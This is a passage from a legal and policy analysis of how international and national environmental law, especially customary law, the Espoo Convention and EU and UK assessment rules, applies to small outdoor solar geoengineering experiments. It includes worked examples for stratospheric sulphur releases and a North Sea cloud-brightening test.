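The temperature limit is harder to apply, because the committee tied it to a 100-year horizon without giving a formula. Reflective, which plans and promotes research on stratospheric aerosol injection, estimates in *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* that each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide released per year would cause 0.07 to 0.17 °C of cooling. By that estimate, the limit would allow one experiment to release 60 to 140 tonnes if the official averaged the cooling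 over a century, but only 0.6 to 1.4 tonnes if it were averaged over one year. A rough calculation for the committee's own example, a ship track that brightens 2,500 square kilometres by more than 15 per cent for six hours, fits the one-year reading much better.

The ambiguity matters little for sulphur, since the mass limit caps the test at one tonne anyway. But the mass limit is oddly strict for sea salt. A coastal station that sprayed a tonne a day for 90 days would use nine times the world's annual allowance, even though very little salt would land on any one spot downwind.

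### How treaties treat small activities

States have faced the same problem in four other settings, and none of their solutions contains a figure.

#### The Biodiversity Convention's research exception

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to prevent climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and proper consideration of the risks. They excepted "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting". To qualify, a study must also respect the rule against harming the environment of other states, be justified by the need for specific data, and undergo a thorough prior assessment of its potential environmental effects.

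Parson and Keith describe the decision as opposing all geoengineering research, which is wrong because of the exception. The Salata Institute's *Solar geoengineering scoping study* (2024) calls the decision a moratorium and reports that the ETC Group, an activist organisation opposed to emerging technologies, helped bring it about. "Moratorium" is more accurate, though the decision is not binding.

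The exception gives researchers less than it seems to, because even a small study needs the prior assessment. "Controlled setting" could mean only a laboratory, which would exclude every outdoor test, or it could include an outdoor site where researchers control the release and can stop it. The second reading seems better, since a closed laboratory would hardly need a reminder about harm to other states, but the first is also reasonable. A one-kilogram release probably does not need the exception, because the decision concerns only activities that may affect biodiversity, and its working definition of geoengineering refers to technologies used on a large scale.

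The term "small scale" has already led to a dispute over an ocean experiment. In 2009 a German-Indian team set out to fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean with iron. Campaigners argued that this broke an earlier biodiversity decision, which had allowed only small studies in coastal waters. The German government halted the experiment, commissioned reviews and then let it go ahead.

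#### Ocean fertilisation

The parties to the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on ocean dumping, agreed in 2008 that states should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. Two years later they adopted a framework for assessing that research. They deliberately left out a size limit, so states should assess every experiment, although a small one needs less information than a large one.

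Under this framework, an official first checks that the proposal is real science, with a proper research question, peer review and a commitment to publish, and that the prospect of profit is not shaping the design. The environmental assessment comes next. The first check would have exposed the Haida project early, because its backers hoped to sell carbon credits and, according to Parson and Keith, lacked adequate measurements and controls. But the framework is not binding, and it could not help when the operator never applied. A binding rule would have had the same problem unless Canada had found out about the voyage in time.

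#### The Antarctic tiers

The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty applies to research as well as tourism and other activities. It has three tiers, each defined using the phrase "minor or transitory".

1. If a preliminary check shows that the impact will be less than minor or transitory, the activity may go ahead at once.
2. If the impact is likely to be minor or transitory, the operator must prepare an initial environmental evaluation.
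3. If the impact is likely to be more than minor or transitory, a comprehensive evaluation is necessary. The state must publish a draft, send it to all the parties for comment and give their joint meeting an opportunity to consider it before making a final decision, although this cannot hold up the decision for more than 15 months.

The parties have never defined "minor or transitory". The "or" is awkward for cloud tests, because a lawyer could argue that a severe loss of rain was transitory if it lasted only a week. A careful official would consider severity and duration together. The protocol is a useful model because its middle tier gives states an option for tests that deserve more than a note in the file but less than a full study with international comment.

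#### The High Seas Agreement

The High Seas Agreement, also called the BBNJ Agreement (for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction"), entered into force in January 2026 and binds only its parties. It borrows the Antarctic phrase but attaches a lighter duty to it. The responsible state must screen an activity on the high seas if the activity may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the marine environment, or if its effects are unknown or poorly understood. A full EIA is required only if the screening gives reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes.

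A state that decides against an EIA must publish that decision. Other parties then have 40 days to register their views, and the state must consider them. Customary law has no rule this precise, but a host state could easily adopt the same step for tests on land.

The "poorly understood" trigger concerns an activity's effects on the marine environment, so it does not cover every experiment with an unknown result. A team may not know how quickly a kilogram of dust will spread at an altitude of 20 kilometres and still be certain that it will not affect the sea below. Spraying clouds from a ship for several weeks is harder to exempt, because nobody can be as sure how rainfall, light and marine life will respond.

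The Agreement would apply most clearly to marine cloud brightening from a ship. It is debatable whether a release high in the stratosphere takes place "in" the high seas beneath it. A test inside a state's own waters or territory can also require an environmental impact assessment (EIA) if it may seriously harm the high seas.

### Three tests under each model

The three tests in the table below all use sulphur dioxide, and the smallest is a one-kilogram balloon release. Legal Planet's *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* describes a release of one or two kilograms as the most controversial experiment then proposed.

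The other two come from Reflective's research plans. The first would involve at least two field seasons, each with one or two releases of about 10 tonnes from a modified aircraft. Another aircraft and balloons would follow each plume for two to four weeks to see how the droplets form and merge. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* describes the second, in which aircraft would release about 25,000 tonnes in one hemisphere during a single season, which would take 100 days of flights at 250 tonnes a day. Satellites could then follow the haze for many months.

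The rows for ocean fertilisation and the Antarctic apply those rules by analogy, since neither set of rules covers these tests. The High Seas row applies only if the release is over the high seas and the Agreement covers it.

| Model | 1 kilogram | 10 tonnes per release | 25,000 tonnes in a season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary law | Brief written screening | Careful screening; an EIA looks unlikely unless there is a local hazard | A full EIA is the safe course |
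| Biodiversity decision | Probably outside it | Exception may apply, after a prior assessment | Too large for the exception |
| Ocean fertilisation framework | Light assessment | Fuller assessment | Very detailed assessment |
| Antarctic protocol | Preliminary check, then proceed | Probably an initial evaluation | Comprehensive evaluation |
| High Seas Agreement | Probably no screening | Screening if the effects are poorly understood | Screening and probably an EIA |
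| Parson and Keith | Proceed, with registration | Roughly at the lower limit | Between the limits, so no rule |
| National Academies | Eligible for a permit after assessment | Ten times too large | 25,000 times too large |

All the models have lenient rules for the one-kilogram release, though most still require some kind of check. They differ on the 10-tonne release. Its forcing, calculated with the Pinatubo formula, peaks at 0.0000017 watts per square metre and averages about 0.0000011 over the first year, which is almost exactly Parson and Keith's lower limit. One such flight would use up the world's allowance for the year under the Academies' proposal. But Reflective estimates that the release would change the temperature by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree and affect ozone 30,000 times less than the La Soufrière eruption did. Those are a proponent's figures, but even if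 they were wrong by a factor of a hundred, significant harm in another country would be hard to find.

The largest test would produce a forcing of about 0.004 watts, or 0.008 on the most pessimistic figures. That falls in the gap that Parson and Keith left because they thought nobody would want to run tests of that size soon, but thirteen years later a published research plan includes one.

Reflective argues that the test would not affect the climate, since the 2024 Ruang eruption released some 300,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide without measurably affecting it. Scaling from Pinatubo gives an ozone loss of only about 0.004 per cent, but such scaling is unreliable for ozone, and Reflective has not yet decided how much material to release. A host state would struggle to defend allowing 100 days of flights without an EIA.

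A limit on global forcing can also exempt a test that might do harm locally. Suppose the coastal station 20 kilometres from a border reduces sunlight by 5 watts per square metre over 100 square kilometres for 90 days. Averaged over the Earth and the year, that is about 0.00000024 watts per square metre, a quarter of Parson and Keith's lower limit. Their proposal would let the test proceed, although customary law would probably require an EIA. The figure is small only because the reduction is averaged over the whole planet, so no government should use a global average as its only limit.

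### Splitting a programme and adding up its effects

An operator can get around a per-release limit by splitting a large programme into small releases. With a limit of 6 tonnes, 25,000 tonnes could be split into roughly 4,200 exempt releases. The Academies' committee worried that, even without bad faith, several countries could each keep within the limit for a single experiment but together exceed the global limit.

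The usual response is to count related releases together. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this approach in a 1999 case against Ireland, which had exempted peat extraction and forestry projects from assessment if they covered less than a certain area. The Court held that a member state may not set limits by size alone, ignoring a project's nature and location, and that it must prevent developers from avoiding assessment by splitting projects. The ruling interprets a European directive and binds only member states, but its reasoning applies easily to outdoor tests. The International Court of Justice similarly considered Costa Rica's road as a whole.

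Officials have to decide which releases belong to the same programme. Good evidence includes a shared research plan, common funding, use of the same aircraft, or a single data set that needs all the releases. Two universities that happen to test similar nozzles in the same year are not running one programme, though the effects of their tests may still add up.

The High Seas Agreement deals with that possibility by defining cumulative impacts to include "the repetition of similar activities over time" as well as the combined effect of different activities. A state screening a test must therefore consider what other operators have done and are likely to do.

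Many exempt tests together would pose little danger to the global climate. Parson and Keith's upper limit is 10,000 times their lower one, so about 10,000 tests at the lower limit would have to take place in one year to reach it. This reasoning does not cover local effects, such as the loss of a season's drizzle, which cannot be measured by counting tonnes worldwide.

### Momentum towards use

Some opponents accept that small tests are physically harmless but expect them to lead to larger ones. Frumhoff and Stephens (2018), in *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise*, argue that results from small experiments will create pressure among researchers and funders to answer questions that only larger, riskier experiments can settle. They add that scientists have often become advocates for the technologies they study. The National Academies acknowledge that early decisions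 about research may create momentum.

Reflective's plans give this worry some support. It estimates that the 10-tonne tests could remove about a quarter of the uncertainty in how much cooling a tonne of sulphur dioxide produces. Differences in droplet size account for roughly 40 per cent of the variation between climate models, and the tests might resolve 60 per cent of that, or 24 per cent overall. The 25,000-tonne test could remove up to two thirds of the uncertainty. Successful small tests would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place, and the large test would be the obvious next step. Reflective writes that going ahead with the large test would probably mean deployment was "under serious consideration", because the aircraft and ground equipment would be close to what deployment needs.

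Reflective says that the large test might not go forward if the small ones showed that models had overestimated the cooling. Learning this from a release of a few tonnes would spare a government a bad decision. Parson and Keith wanted their moratorium to be long and firm enough to reassure people that small research would not lead to deployment without scrutiny. Parson called the two limits a potential bargain between supporters and opponents of research.

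However, a moratorium on tests above 0.01 watts would still allow the 25,000-tonne test, which Reflective associates with deployment. To reassure opponents, the upper limit needs to be reduced, perhaps to 0.001 watts, or about 6,000 tonnes. A state that adopts only the lower limit would exempt small tests without offering opponents a moratorium on large ones in return.

The worry about momentum is a fairly good political argument for tying exemptions to a ceiling, but it does not change what the duty of prevention requires for a particular small test.

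### Concern that has nothing to do with size

Size limits also do not address objections to a test's purpose, such as those raised by critics of SPICE and the Harvard balloon. Stilgoe compares this to the French dispute over genetically modified crops. Before 1996, researchers ran thousands of field trials without attracting wider interest. In the next decade, activists destroyed trial plots, and the public debate became more about who would control the future of farming than about health and environmental risks.

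Frumhoff and Stephens expect that even a small test will lead governments and citizens' groups far beyond its physical reach to demand a say. They want a process for obtaining informed consent from other countries, with developing nations in a leading role, and they insist that rejection must be a possible outcome. More modestly, the Academies' committee thought that a test with negligible physical impacts might still call for dedicated public engagement, and that merely informing people or inviting comments would probably not be enough once research moved outdoors.

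Parson and Keith reply that a rule based on purpose treats identical acts differently. A single aircraft flight, a fish farm or a sewage outfall may disturb the environment more than a geoengineering test, and nobody proposes to ban those. Strict rules for tests with a particular purpose would also tempt researchers to claim a different one. Some American states have passed laws that depend on purpose. Tennessee's 2024 law, for example, prohibits releases made with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. A researcher could argue that a release meant only to measure how droplets merge has no such purpose, whatever its size.

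They are right about the legal duties to assess, notify and consult, which depend on risk and harm. But that is no reason for a government to keep harmless tests quiet. A public register can address political concern without requiring officials to treat a kilogram of dust as dangerous. Redmond Roche and colleagues go further and want regulators to consider a test's intent as well as its regulatory implications. That may be sensible for domestic permits, provided officials record separately whether the test could harm another state.

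### Programme limits, registers and tiers

The Academies' worldwide limit of 10 tonnes a year would cover releases split across borders, but nobody is responsible for adding up the releases or dividing the allowance among countries. If a dozen countries each wanted to release a tonne, the last two would push the total over the limit, even though their releases were no larger than the others'. The committee advised each country to stay well below the limit, but this helps only if governments know what the others are planning.

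The committee pointed to two precedents for an international register, the World Health Organization's register of human genome trials and a register of weather modification projects that the World Meteorological Organization set up in the 1960s. It suggested that research funders and scientific journals could require registration. This would work well for universities, which need grants and publications, but badly for a company like Make Sunsets, which needs neither. A government can cover such companies by making registration a condition of the permit and penalizing anyone who launches without a permit.

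Exempting the smallest tests from registration would save very little work and would hide the information needed to detect when a large test has been split into smaller ones. It could also add to mistrust. The British research funder ARIA has promised to publish an environmental impact assessment before any controlled, small-scale outdoor experiment in its cooling programme begins, although customary law would not require a full assessment for many of them. The experiments in Britain will begin in late 2027 at the earliest. Preparing the assessments takes some time, but it gives neighbouring governments a document to check instead of an assurance that the test is small.

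A host state that wants numerical limits could combine them with the Antarctic tiers. It might let a plan go ahead after a short written screening if its releases over two years totalled less than one tonne of a well-understood, low-toxicity material. Larger plans would need an initial evaluation, and any plan with a risk of significant harm abroad would need a full EIA. The one-tonne limit would affect only how much paperwork the operator starts with. An official could move a test to a higher tier because of its location, material or method, and would always do so for cloud spraying close to a border.

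Under such a rule, the one-kilogram balloon flight would need only screening and registration. Reflective's smaller test would count as a single plan of up to 40 tonnes, so it would need an initial evaluation even though each release might seem negligible on its own.

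## Deciding whether the Espoo Convention applies

If the host state and a possible affected state have both joined the Espoo Convention, the official also needs to check whether the treaty applies after screening the test under customary law. The treaty has its own definitions and list of activities, so a test can trigger duties under one body of law and not the other. If the answer to any of the early questions is no, the treaty usually doesn't apply. The customary duties remain, because Article 2(10) preserves states' other obligations to each other under international law.

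### Parties and permits

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members include North American and Central Asian countries, administers the Espoo Convention. The current text is in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017). Both the state where the test takes place and the state it could affect must be parties. A British test that threatened Norway would meet this condition. One that threatened Iceland would not, because Iceland signed the treaty but never ratified it.

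Countries outside the region cannot yet join the Convention. A 2001 amendment would let any member of the United Nations join, but only after every state that was a party at the time has ratified it. In June 2026 the European Union was still urging the United Kingdom and Armenia to ratify it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026).

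The activity must also start, at least partly, in an area under a party's jurisdiction. A ship spraying on the high seas does not meet this test, although its flag state is still responsible for it under customary law. The exclusive economic zone, which runs from the 12-mile limit of the territorial sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, is a less clear case. The law of the sea gives the coastal state jurisdiction there over marine research and protection of the marine environment, and the Espoo list includes offshore oil and gas production, much of which takes place beyond 12 miles. The Centre for Future Generations' *Doesn’t existing international law already prevent the deployment of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* places the zone outside any state's jurisdiction, which is right about sovereignty over airspace but too broad for deciding whether the convention applies.

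The test must also be a "proposed activity", which the treaty defines as one that needs a decision by a competent authority under a national procedure. A balloon launch usually needs clearance from the aviation authority, and a spray test at sea may need a marine licence. The definition doesn't require the authority to be an environmental one, so an aviation permit might be enough. A funder's approval, like the one the British research council withheld from SPICE, is less likely to count, because a grant condition is hardly a national procedure for permitting an activity.

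Read literally, this definition lets a country avoid the duty to notify by not requiring a permit for a test, because without a decision there is no proposed activity. The country could still be in breach of customary law, under which a host state should require authorization for risky activities.

A "major change" to an existing activity also counts as a proposed activity. A team that returned for a second season with ten times as many sprayers would probably be making a major change, so the official should not assume that the first permit settles whether the Convention applies.

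### The list, and how an unlisted test can get onto it

Appendix I to the treaty lists 22 kinds of activity, including oil refineries, motorways, large dams, major wind farms and piggeries with more than 900 sows. It does not mention research flights, balloons, cloud spraying or weather modification. A very large programme might need something on the list, such as an airport with a runway of at least 2,100 metres. The treaty would then cover building the airport, but not releasing particles from the aircraft that used it.

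An unlisted test can still come in through Article 2(5). Either state may ask to discuss whether an unlisted activity is likely to cause a significant adverse impact across the border, and the other must then enter into discussions. If they agree that it is, they treat the activity as if it were on the list. Appendix III offers three criteria, any one of which may be enough:

- Size: the activity is large for its type.
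- Location: it is in or near an especially sensitive or important area, such as a protected wetland or a nature reserve, or in a place where it would probably have significant effects on the population.
- Effects: they are particularly complex and potentially adverse. Examples are serious effects on people or valued species, a threat to how people use the affected area, and a load that the environment cannot sustain.

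The states must consider activities close to a border as well as remote ones whose effects might appear far away.

Whether a test meets the size criterion depends on which "type" of activity it is compared with. Three months of daily cloud spraying is tiny for an industrial emission but large for a cloud experiment. The second comparison seems more natural, but it would also make an unusually big test of a harmless kind look important, so size alone should not decide the matter. For a coastal station 20 kilometres upwind of another country's farms, location and effects are both reasons to treat the test as listed. Releasing a kilogram of mineral dust from a balloon meets none of the criteria.

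Article 2(5) has two weaknesses. The host state has no duty under the treaty to announce an unlisted test, so its neighbour may not know there is anything to discuss. The host state can also discuss the test in good faith, disagree and go ahead without breaching Article 2(5). A public register of tests would help with the first problem. Neighbouring states could deal with the second by agreeing in advance which tests they will treat as listed, since the treaty encourages parties to agree thresholds for particular places or activities.

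### Impacts "exclusively of a global nature"

The treaty's definition of a transboundary impact leaves out any impact that is "exclusively of a global nature". This matters most for releases into the stratosphere.

A host state could argue that stratospheric sulphur tests fall under the Convention's exclusion for exclusively global impacts, because any cooling or ozone loss they cause is spread over many countries. The Espoo procedure depends on the host state being able to identify its affected neighbours, write to them and consult their public, which would make little sense if all the other parties were equally affected. The drafters presumably meant to exclude the effects of carbon dioxide, and on this view stratospheric sulphur is no different.

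An affected state would reply that the word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrow, so the treaty still covers an impact with any regional component. The treaty's definition of "impact" includes climate, so the drafters can't have meant to ignore it altogether. The Centre for Future Generations warns that large releases confined to one hemisphere could shift the monsoon, drying some regions and flooding others.

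Uneven effects alone cannot take an impact outside the treaty's exclusion of purely global impacts. Global warming also dries some regions and floods others, so the exclusion would then cover nothing. A better test is whether moving the source would change who is harmed. A power station's carbon dioxide harms the same people whether it is emitted in Spain or Finland. With sulphur released from an aircraft, the location matters because latitude, along with season, affects where the haze spreads and which regions lose rain. On this test, the treaty covers the regional effects of a large stratospheric release. No authoritative ruling supports this reading, and a host state could reasonably contest it.

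The argument has little practical importance for a release of a few kilograms, or even 10 tonnes, because the worldwide effects are far too small to be significant on either reading. It would matter for a plan like Reflective's to release 25,000 tonnes in one hemisphere. If the exclusion did apply, *International legal framework for geoengineering* (Du, 2016) identifies a possible substitute in the UN climate convention, which requires parties to use suitable methods, such as impact assessments, to minimise the adverse effects of their measures to mitigate or adapt to climate change. It is debatable whether solar geoengineering is such a measure.

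Cloud tests do not raise this difficulty. A brightened cloud shades the area beneath it, and any loss of drizzle occurs nearby or downwind. If the affected area is under another party's jurisdiction, the impact is transboundary in the ordinary sense.

### The procedure and its timing

Once a test counts as a listed activity that is likely to cause significant harm across the border, the full procedure applies.

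| Step | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 3) | The host state describes the activity, any known effects across the border and the decision it has to take | As early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public |
| Reply (Article 3) | The affected state says whether it wants to take part | By the date in the notice |
| Documentation (Article 4) | The host state sends over the environmental impact assessment (EIA) | Before the decision |
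| Public comment (Articles 3 and 4) | Both states make sure that people in the affected area can comment | A reasonable time before the decision |
| Consultation (Article 5) | The states discuss the effects, ways to reduce them and possibly alternatives, including not going ahead | Without undue delay once the EIA is complete |
| Decision (Article 6) | The host state takes due account of the EIA, the comments and the talks, and sends its decision with reasons | After the consultation |

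The Convention sets no fixed number of days for any of these steps. The host state sets a reasonable date for the reply, and the two states agree on the length of the consultation when it begins. If the affected state declines to take part or does not reply in time, the rest of the procedure no longer applies and the host state follows its own law. A foreign ministry that overlooks the notification can therefore lose its country's right to take part.

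The host state must give people across the border an opportunity to participate equivalent to the one it gives its own public. For a cloud test, that would probably mean translating the main documents and accepting comments from abroad, even if only a few fishing crews were interested. The affected state must also promptly supply any reasonably obtainable information about its own environment that is needed for the EIA.

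The affected state has no veto. But if either state learns something before work begins that could have materially changed the decision, it must tell the other immediately, and either may then ask for new consultations. This rule could matter a great deal for a staged programme, because results often arrive between tests. Either state can also ask that they decide together whether to monitor the activity afterwards.

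Article 2(8) of the Convention preserves national laws that protect industrial secrets and national security, so the host state may be able to leave an operator's secret particle recipe out of the notice. The article concerns information, and on its wording it does not excuse a state from giving notice. The European Union seems to read it more broadly. In June 2026 it told the other parties that Article 2(8) covers Poland's border defences, after the Convention's compliance committee had examined a barrier through the Białowieża Forest, on the border with Belarus.

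### The inquiry commission

An affected state that thinks it should have received notice of a listed activity can require the host state to exchange enough information for them to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If they still disagree, either state may put the question to an inquiry commission of three experts. Each state appoints one expert, and those two choose a president who has no ties to either country.

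The treaty does set deadlines for the inquiry procedure. If both sides cooperate, the second appointment may take a month, the choice of president two months and the opinion another two, for a total of five months. If the host state refuses to appoint anyone, the head of UNECE steps in, and filling the seats can take six months. The opinion then takes two to four more, bringing the total to eight to ten. The opinion is advisory, and the inquiry rules don't require the host state to suspend work while the experts deliberate, so a three-month spraying season could be over before they had met.

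The first inquiry took much longer than the deadlines suggest. Romania asked for it in August 2004 because of a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube Delta, and the commission gave its opinion in July 2006. Both governments then told a meeting of the parties' working group that they would follow the commission's advice on cooperation (UNECE 2007).

The inquiry rules refer only to activities listed in Appendix I, so a state that disagrees with its neighbour about an unlisted outdoor test cannot force an inquiry. The two states can still agree to appoint three experts.

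### Hinkley Point C and the meaning of "likely"

The duty to notify applies when a listed activity is "likely" to cause significant harm across a border. The Implementation Committee, which reviews whether parties comply with the treaty, has read "likely" much more loosely than "more likely than not", which is what the word might mean in everyday English.

The best-known dispute concerns Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station on the Bristol Channel, about 150 miles from the Irish coast according to Energy Voice. The United Kingdom approved the plant in March 2013 without notifying other countries, because it thought significant harm abroad unlikely. The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment and the German member of parliament Sylvia Kotting-Uhl complained to the Committee that month. After a hearing, the Committee's chair wrote to the British government that "even a low likelihood"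 of significant harm should require notice. The Irish Environmental Network's *UN Committee finds ‘profound suspicion of non–compliance’ over UK nuclear plant* quotes the letter. In 2008, the Committee had similarly reasoned about Ukraine's canal that a state must give notice unless it can exclude a significant impact.

The Committee then found the United Kingdom in breach, but its findings need the parties' support, as the energy minister Andrea Leadsom told Parliament (*Hinkley Point C Power Station*, 2016). When the parties met in Minsk in June 2017, they did not endorse the Committee's recommendations. A month later the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany denying any breach, but offered it the plant's environmental information and a chance to comment. In February 2019 the parties adopted a decision on British compliance by a three-quarters majority vote, though they adopted most of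 that session's decisions by consensus. The Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) reports that the parties at the session described its decisions as binding on all parties.

The case is good evidence that a small probability of enormous harm can be enough for the Espoo Convention to apply, as it can be under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. The compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty on public participation, reasoned similarly about Hinkley. It held that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be even if one is very unlikely, according to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*.

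Even under the Committee's reading in this case, an outdoor test requires notice only if its possible impact would be significant. Nuclear power stations are also on the Appendix I list, so the Committee did not have to consider how Article 2(5) works when the host state thinks a test harmless. The Committee's reading would be more useful to a country worried about a very large stratospheric test, because nobody could exclude the possibility that such a test would cause a damaging shift in rainfall.

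Nuclear power still accounts for many of the compliance disputes. In November 2025 the Committee found France in breach for extending the life of the Tricastin-1 reactor without a cross-border assessment, according to the Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The parties also needed to confirm that finding, and had scheduled their next meeting for the first week of December 2026. If they accept it, the case will strengthen the argument that extending an activity can require a new procedure. That argument would be relevant to a test programme that keeps adding seasons.

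### The European Union's directive

European Union members carry out the treaty mainly through the Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive of 2011, which the Union amended in 2014. The Council noted in 2019 that the Espoo bodies' interpretation of the treaty can affect how the Directive is read. Projects in the Directive's Annex I always need an EIA. For projects in Annex II, each member state decides whether an EIA is needed, either case by case or by setting thresholds. A member state must inform another when a project covered by the Directive is likely to have significant effects there.

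Neither annex lists research flights, balloon releases or cloud spraying. Annex II's entry for testing new methods covers only temporary versions of Annex I projects, such as a trial chemical plant that will run for no more than two years. It does not cover a spray test, because a spray test is not a small version of any Annex I project.

A research flight may not be a "project". The Directive defines projects as construction works, installations and other interventions in the natural surroundings and landscape. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that renewing Brussels Airport's operating permit was not a project, because it involved no works or interventions that altered the site. By that reasoning, a flight that releases particles is not a project either. A coastal spraying station is more likely to qualify because it has to be installed, but it would still have to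 be covered by one of the lists.

Redmond Roche and colleagues expect many useful tests to cross a regulatory threshold, but flights and sprays are unlikely to fall within the Directive's project lists. The Habitats Directive is a more plausible threshold because it has no list of activities. It requires an assessment of any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on a protected European site. In 2004 the Court accepted that mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea was a project and applied the Habitats Directive to it. Cockle dredging disturbs the seabed directly, so it is an imperfect comparison for flights and sprays, but an official should at least check for protected sites downwind.

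### British rules

The United Kingdom copied the Directive's lists into several sets of regulations and kept them when it left the European Union. The Planning Inspectorate, a government agency, checks each major infrastructure project for effects on other European countries. *Regulation 32 Transboundary Screening* (2021) records that the Inspectorate screened the plans for the Sizewell C nuclear power station three times as the application developed. It identified the Netherlands for notification the first time and no country in the two later rounds. Repeating the check whenever the plans change would suit a staged test programme.

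Ireland was not on the Inspectorate's list, but it still received notice in July 2020 and held a nationwide consultation. On 20 July 2022 the Irish government received the British decision to approve the plant, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application*. Hinkley may have made British officials more careful about whom they notify. Two years would be a long wait for a research team, but a power station needs far more study than a month of spraying.

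The Marine Works (Environmental Impact Assessment) Regulations 2007 also rely on the lists, so they do not require an EIA for a cloud test. The Marine and Coastal Access Act 2009 requires a licence to deposit a substance in the sea from a vessel. It is debatable whether that includes seawater sprayed at the clouds, most of which eventually falls back. ARIA has promised to publish an EIA before any outdoor experiment it funds, which goes further than these regulations but does not bind anyone else.

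### A cloud test in the North Sea

Suppose a British university wants to spray sea salt into low clouds from a ship in the British part of the North Sea. The ship will stay 30 kilometres west of the maritime boundary with the Netherlands and 150 kilometres from the Dutch coast. It will spray for eight hours a day on 20 days in June. A protected area of Dutch seabed lies just across the boundary.

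| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Are both states parties? | Yes |
| Does the test start in an area under British jurisdiction? | Yes, in the exclusive economic zone |
| Does it need an official decision? | Yes, if the licensing authority treats the spray as a deposit in the sea |
| Is it on the Appendix I list? | No |
| Could it have an impact that is not exclusively global? | Yes, because the clouds may drift into Dutch waters |
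| Is significant harm there likely? | Probably not |

With a westerly wind of 7 metres per second, or about 25 kilometres an hour, the brightened cloud would cross the boundary after about 70 minutes. If each track lasted four hours, it would fade about 100 kilometres downwind, 70 kilometres inside Dutch waters and 50 kilometres short of the coast.

Keith and colleagues put the peak forcing beneath the clouds in a single-ship test at 5 to 50 watts per square metre. If the wind never changed and the same strip of sea lost the full 50 watts for eight hours on all 20 days, the loss averaged over the 30 days of June would be about 11 watts per square metre. That is between 5 and 6 per cent of the very roughly 200 watts the sea there receives in June. If the wind shifted and the strip was under the track on only five of the 20 days, the loss would be less than 1.5 per cent. Ordinary differences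 in cloudiness from one June to the next change the sunlight by more than that. Any loss of drizzle over open water would harm hardly anyone, and a month of slightly dimmer light would be unlikely to affect the protected seabed.

The assumption that the track lasts four hours is the weak point. A track that lasted six hours would reach the Dutch coast, where a loss of rain could matter more. The official should ask for measurements from shorter trials, and could permit spraying only on days when the track is forecast to fade over the sea.

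With that condition, the United Kingdom would have no duty under the treaty to notify the Netherlands. The Dutch government could still ask for talks under Article 2(5), and the British would have to hold them. The Dutch could argue that the test is large, because 20 days is long for a cloud experiment, and could point to the protected area as a concern about location. The British answer on effects is stronger than either point, but it depends on data the Dutch have not seen.

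The sensible course is to write first and offer the talks. For illustration, if the letter went out on 1 September, the Dutch could have until mid-October to reply. The university could finish a short assessment by mid-January, people in both countries could comment until the end of February, and the governments could talk until mid-April. A decision on 1 May would leave a month before the ship sailed, so a cooperative procedure can fit within one winter.

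The answer would change for the largest cloud test in the 2014 collection, in which several ships would brighten 40,000 square kilometres of cloud over four runs of four weeks. The treated area would be nearly as large as the Netherlands, and peak forcing would reach up to 100 watts per square metre. The tracks would overlap and reach land more often. All three Appendix III criteria would then apply, and the United Kingdom should agree to treat the test as if it were listed.

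## Preparing the assessment

Once screening shows that a test needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA), the host state has to decide what goes into it. Customary law leaves this largely to each state. The most useful international list is in Appendix II of the Espoo Convention. Under it, an EIA must describe:

- the activity and its purpose
- the reasonable alternatives, where appropriate, including doing nothing
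- the environment likely to be affected
- the likely effects and how significant they are
- the measures to reduce them
- the methods, assumptions and data behind the predictions
- the gaps in knowledge
- plans for monitoring, where appropriate

It must also include a summary for non-specialists. The table adapts this list to outdoor tests. The entries for customary law are partly inferences. For example, they include the dose because an EIA without it could hardly show whether the test might harm a neighbour.

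| Item | Question for the applicant | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and alternatives | What will the test find out, and could a laboratory or model do the same? | Espoo requires the purpose, and alternatives where appropriate; otherwise good practice |
| Baseline | What are the air, rainfall and wildlife like without the test? | Espoo requires it; custom implies it |
| Material and dose | What will the team release, how much and for how long? | Espoo requires it; custom implies it |
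| Transport and deposition | Where will the material go and where will it land? | Required where it could harm another state |
| Ozone and health | Could it damage the ozone layer or people's lungs? | Required where it could harm another state |
| Worst case | What is the most serious plausible outcome? | Custom requires states to consider plausible risks |
| Cumulative effects | What do other tests and later stages add? | Custom, as the Court restated it in 2025 |
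| Monitoring | Who will measure the effects, and where? | Custom requires it where necessary |
| Stopping rules | What result would end the test early? | Good practice |
| Publication | Who can read the EIA and the results? | Espoo requires access for the public in affected areas; wider publication is good practice |

### From the purpose to the worst case

There are good general reasons for field tests, but an applicant still has to explain why a particular question needs a particular release. In SRM360's *SRM Field Experiments*, the glaciologist John Moore explains that a cold laboratory gives researchers at most about ten square metres of ice, with no weather or currents. Daniel Harrison, who leads cloud-brightening tests over Australia's Great Barrier Reef, adds that he would not trust models too far until field data had confirmed them. Some field data can come from ships that are already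 at sea. In 2011, American researchers studying clouds off a ship's stern also measured the effects of passing cargo ships. An applicant for a cloud test should explain what researchers could not learn from such ships.

The baseline needs measurements from before the test and from places or days without it. One earlier season is not enough to estimate normal rainfall reliably. A team spraying clouds could choose its spraying days at random and compare them with the days without spraying.

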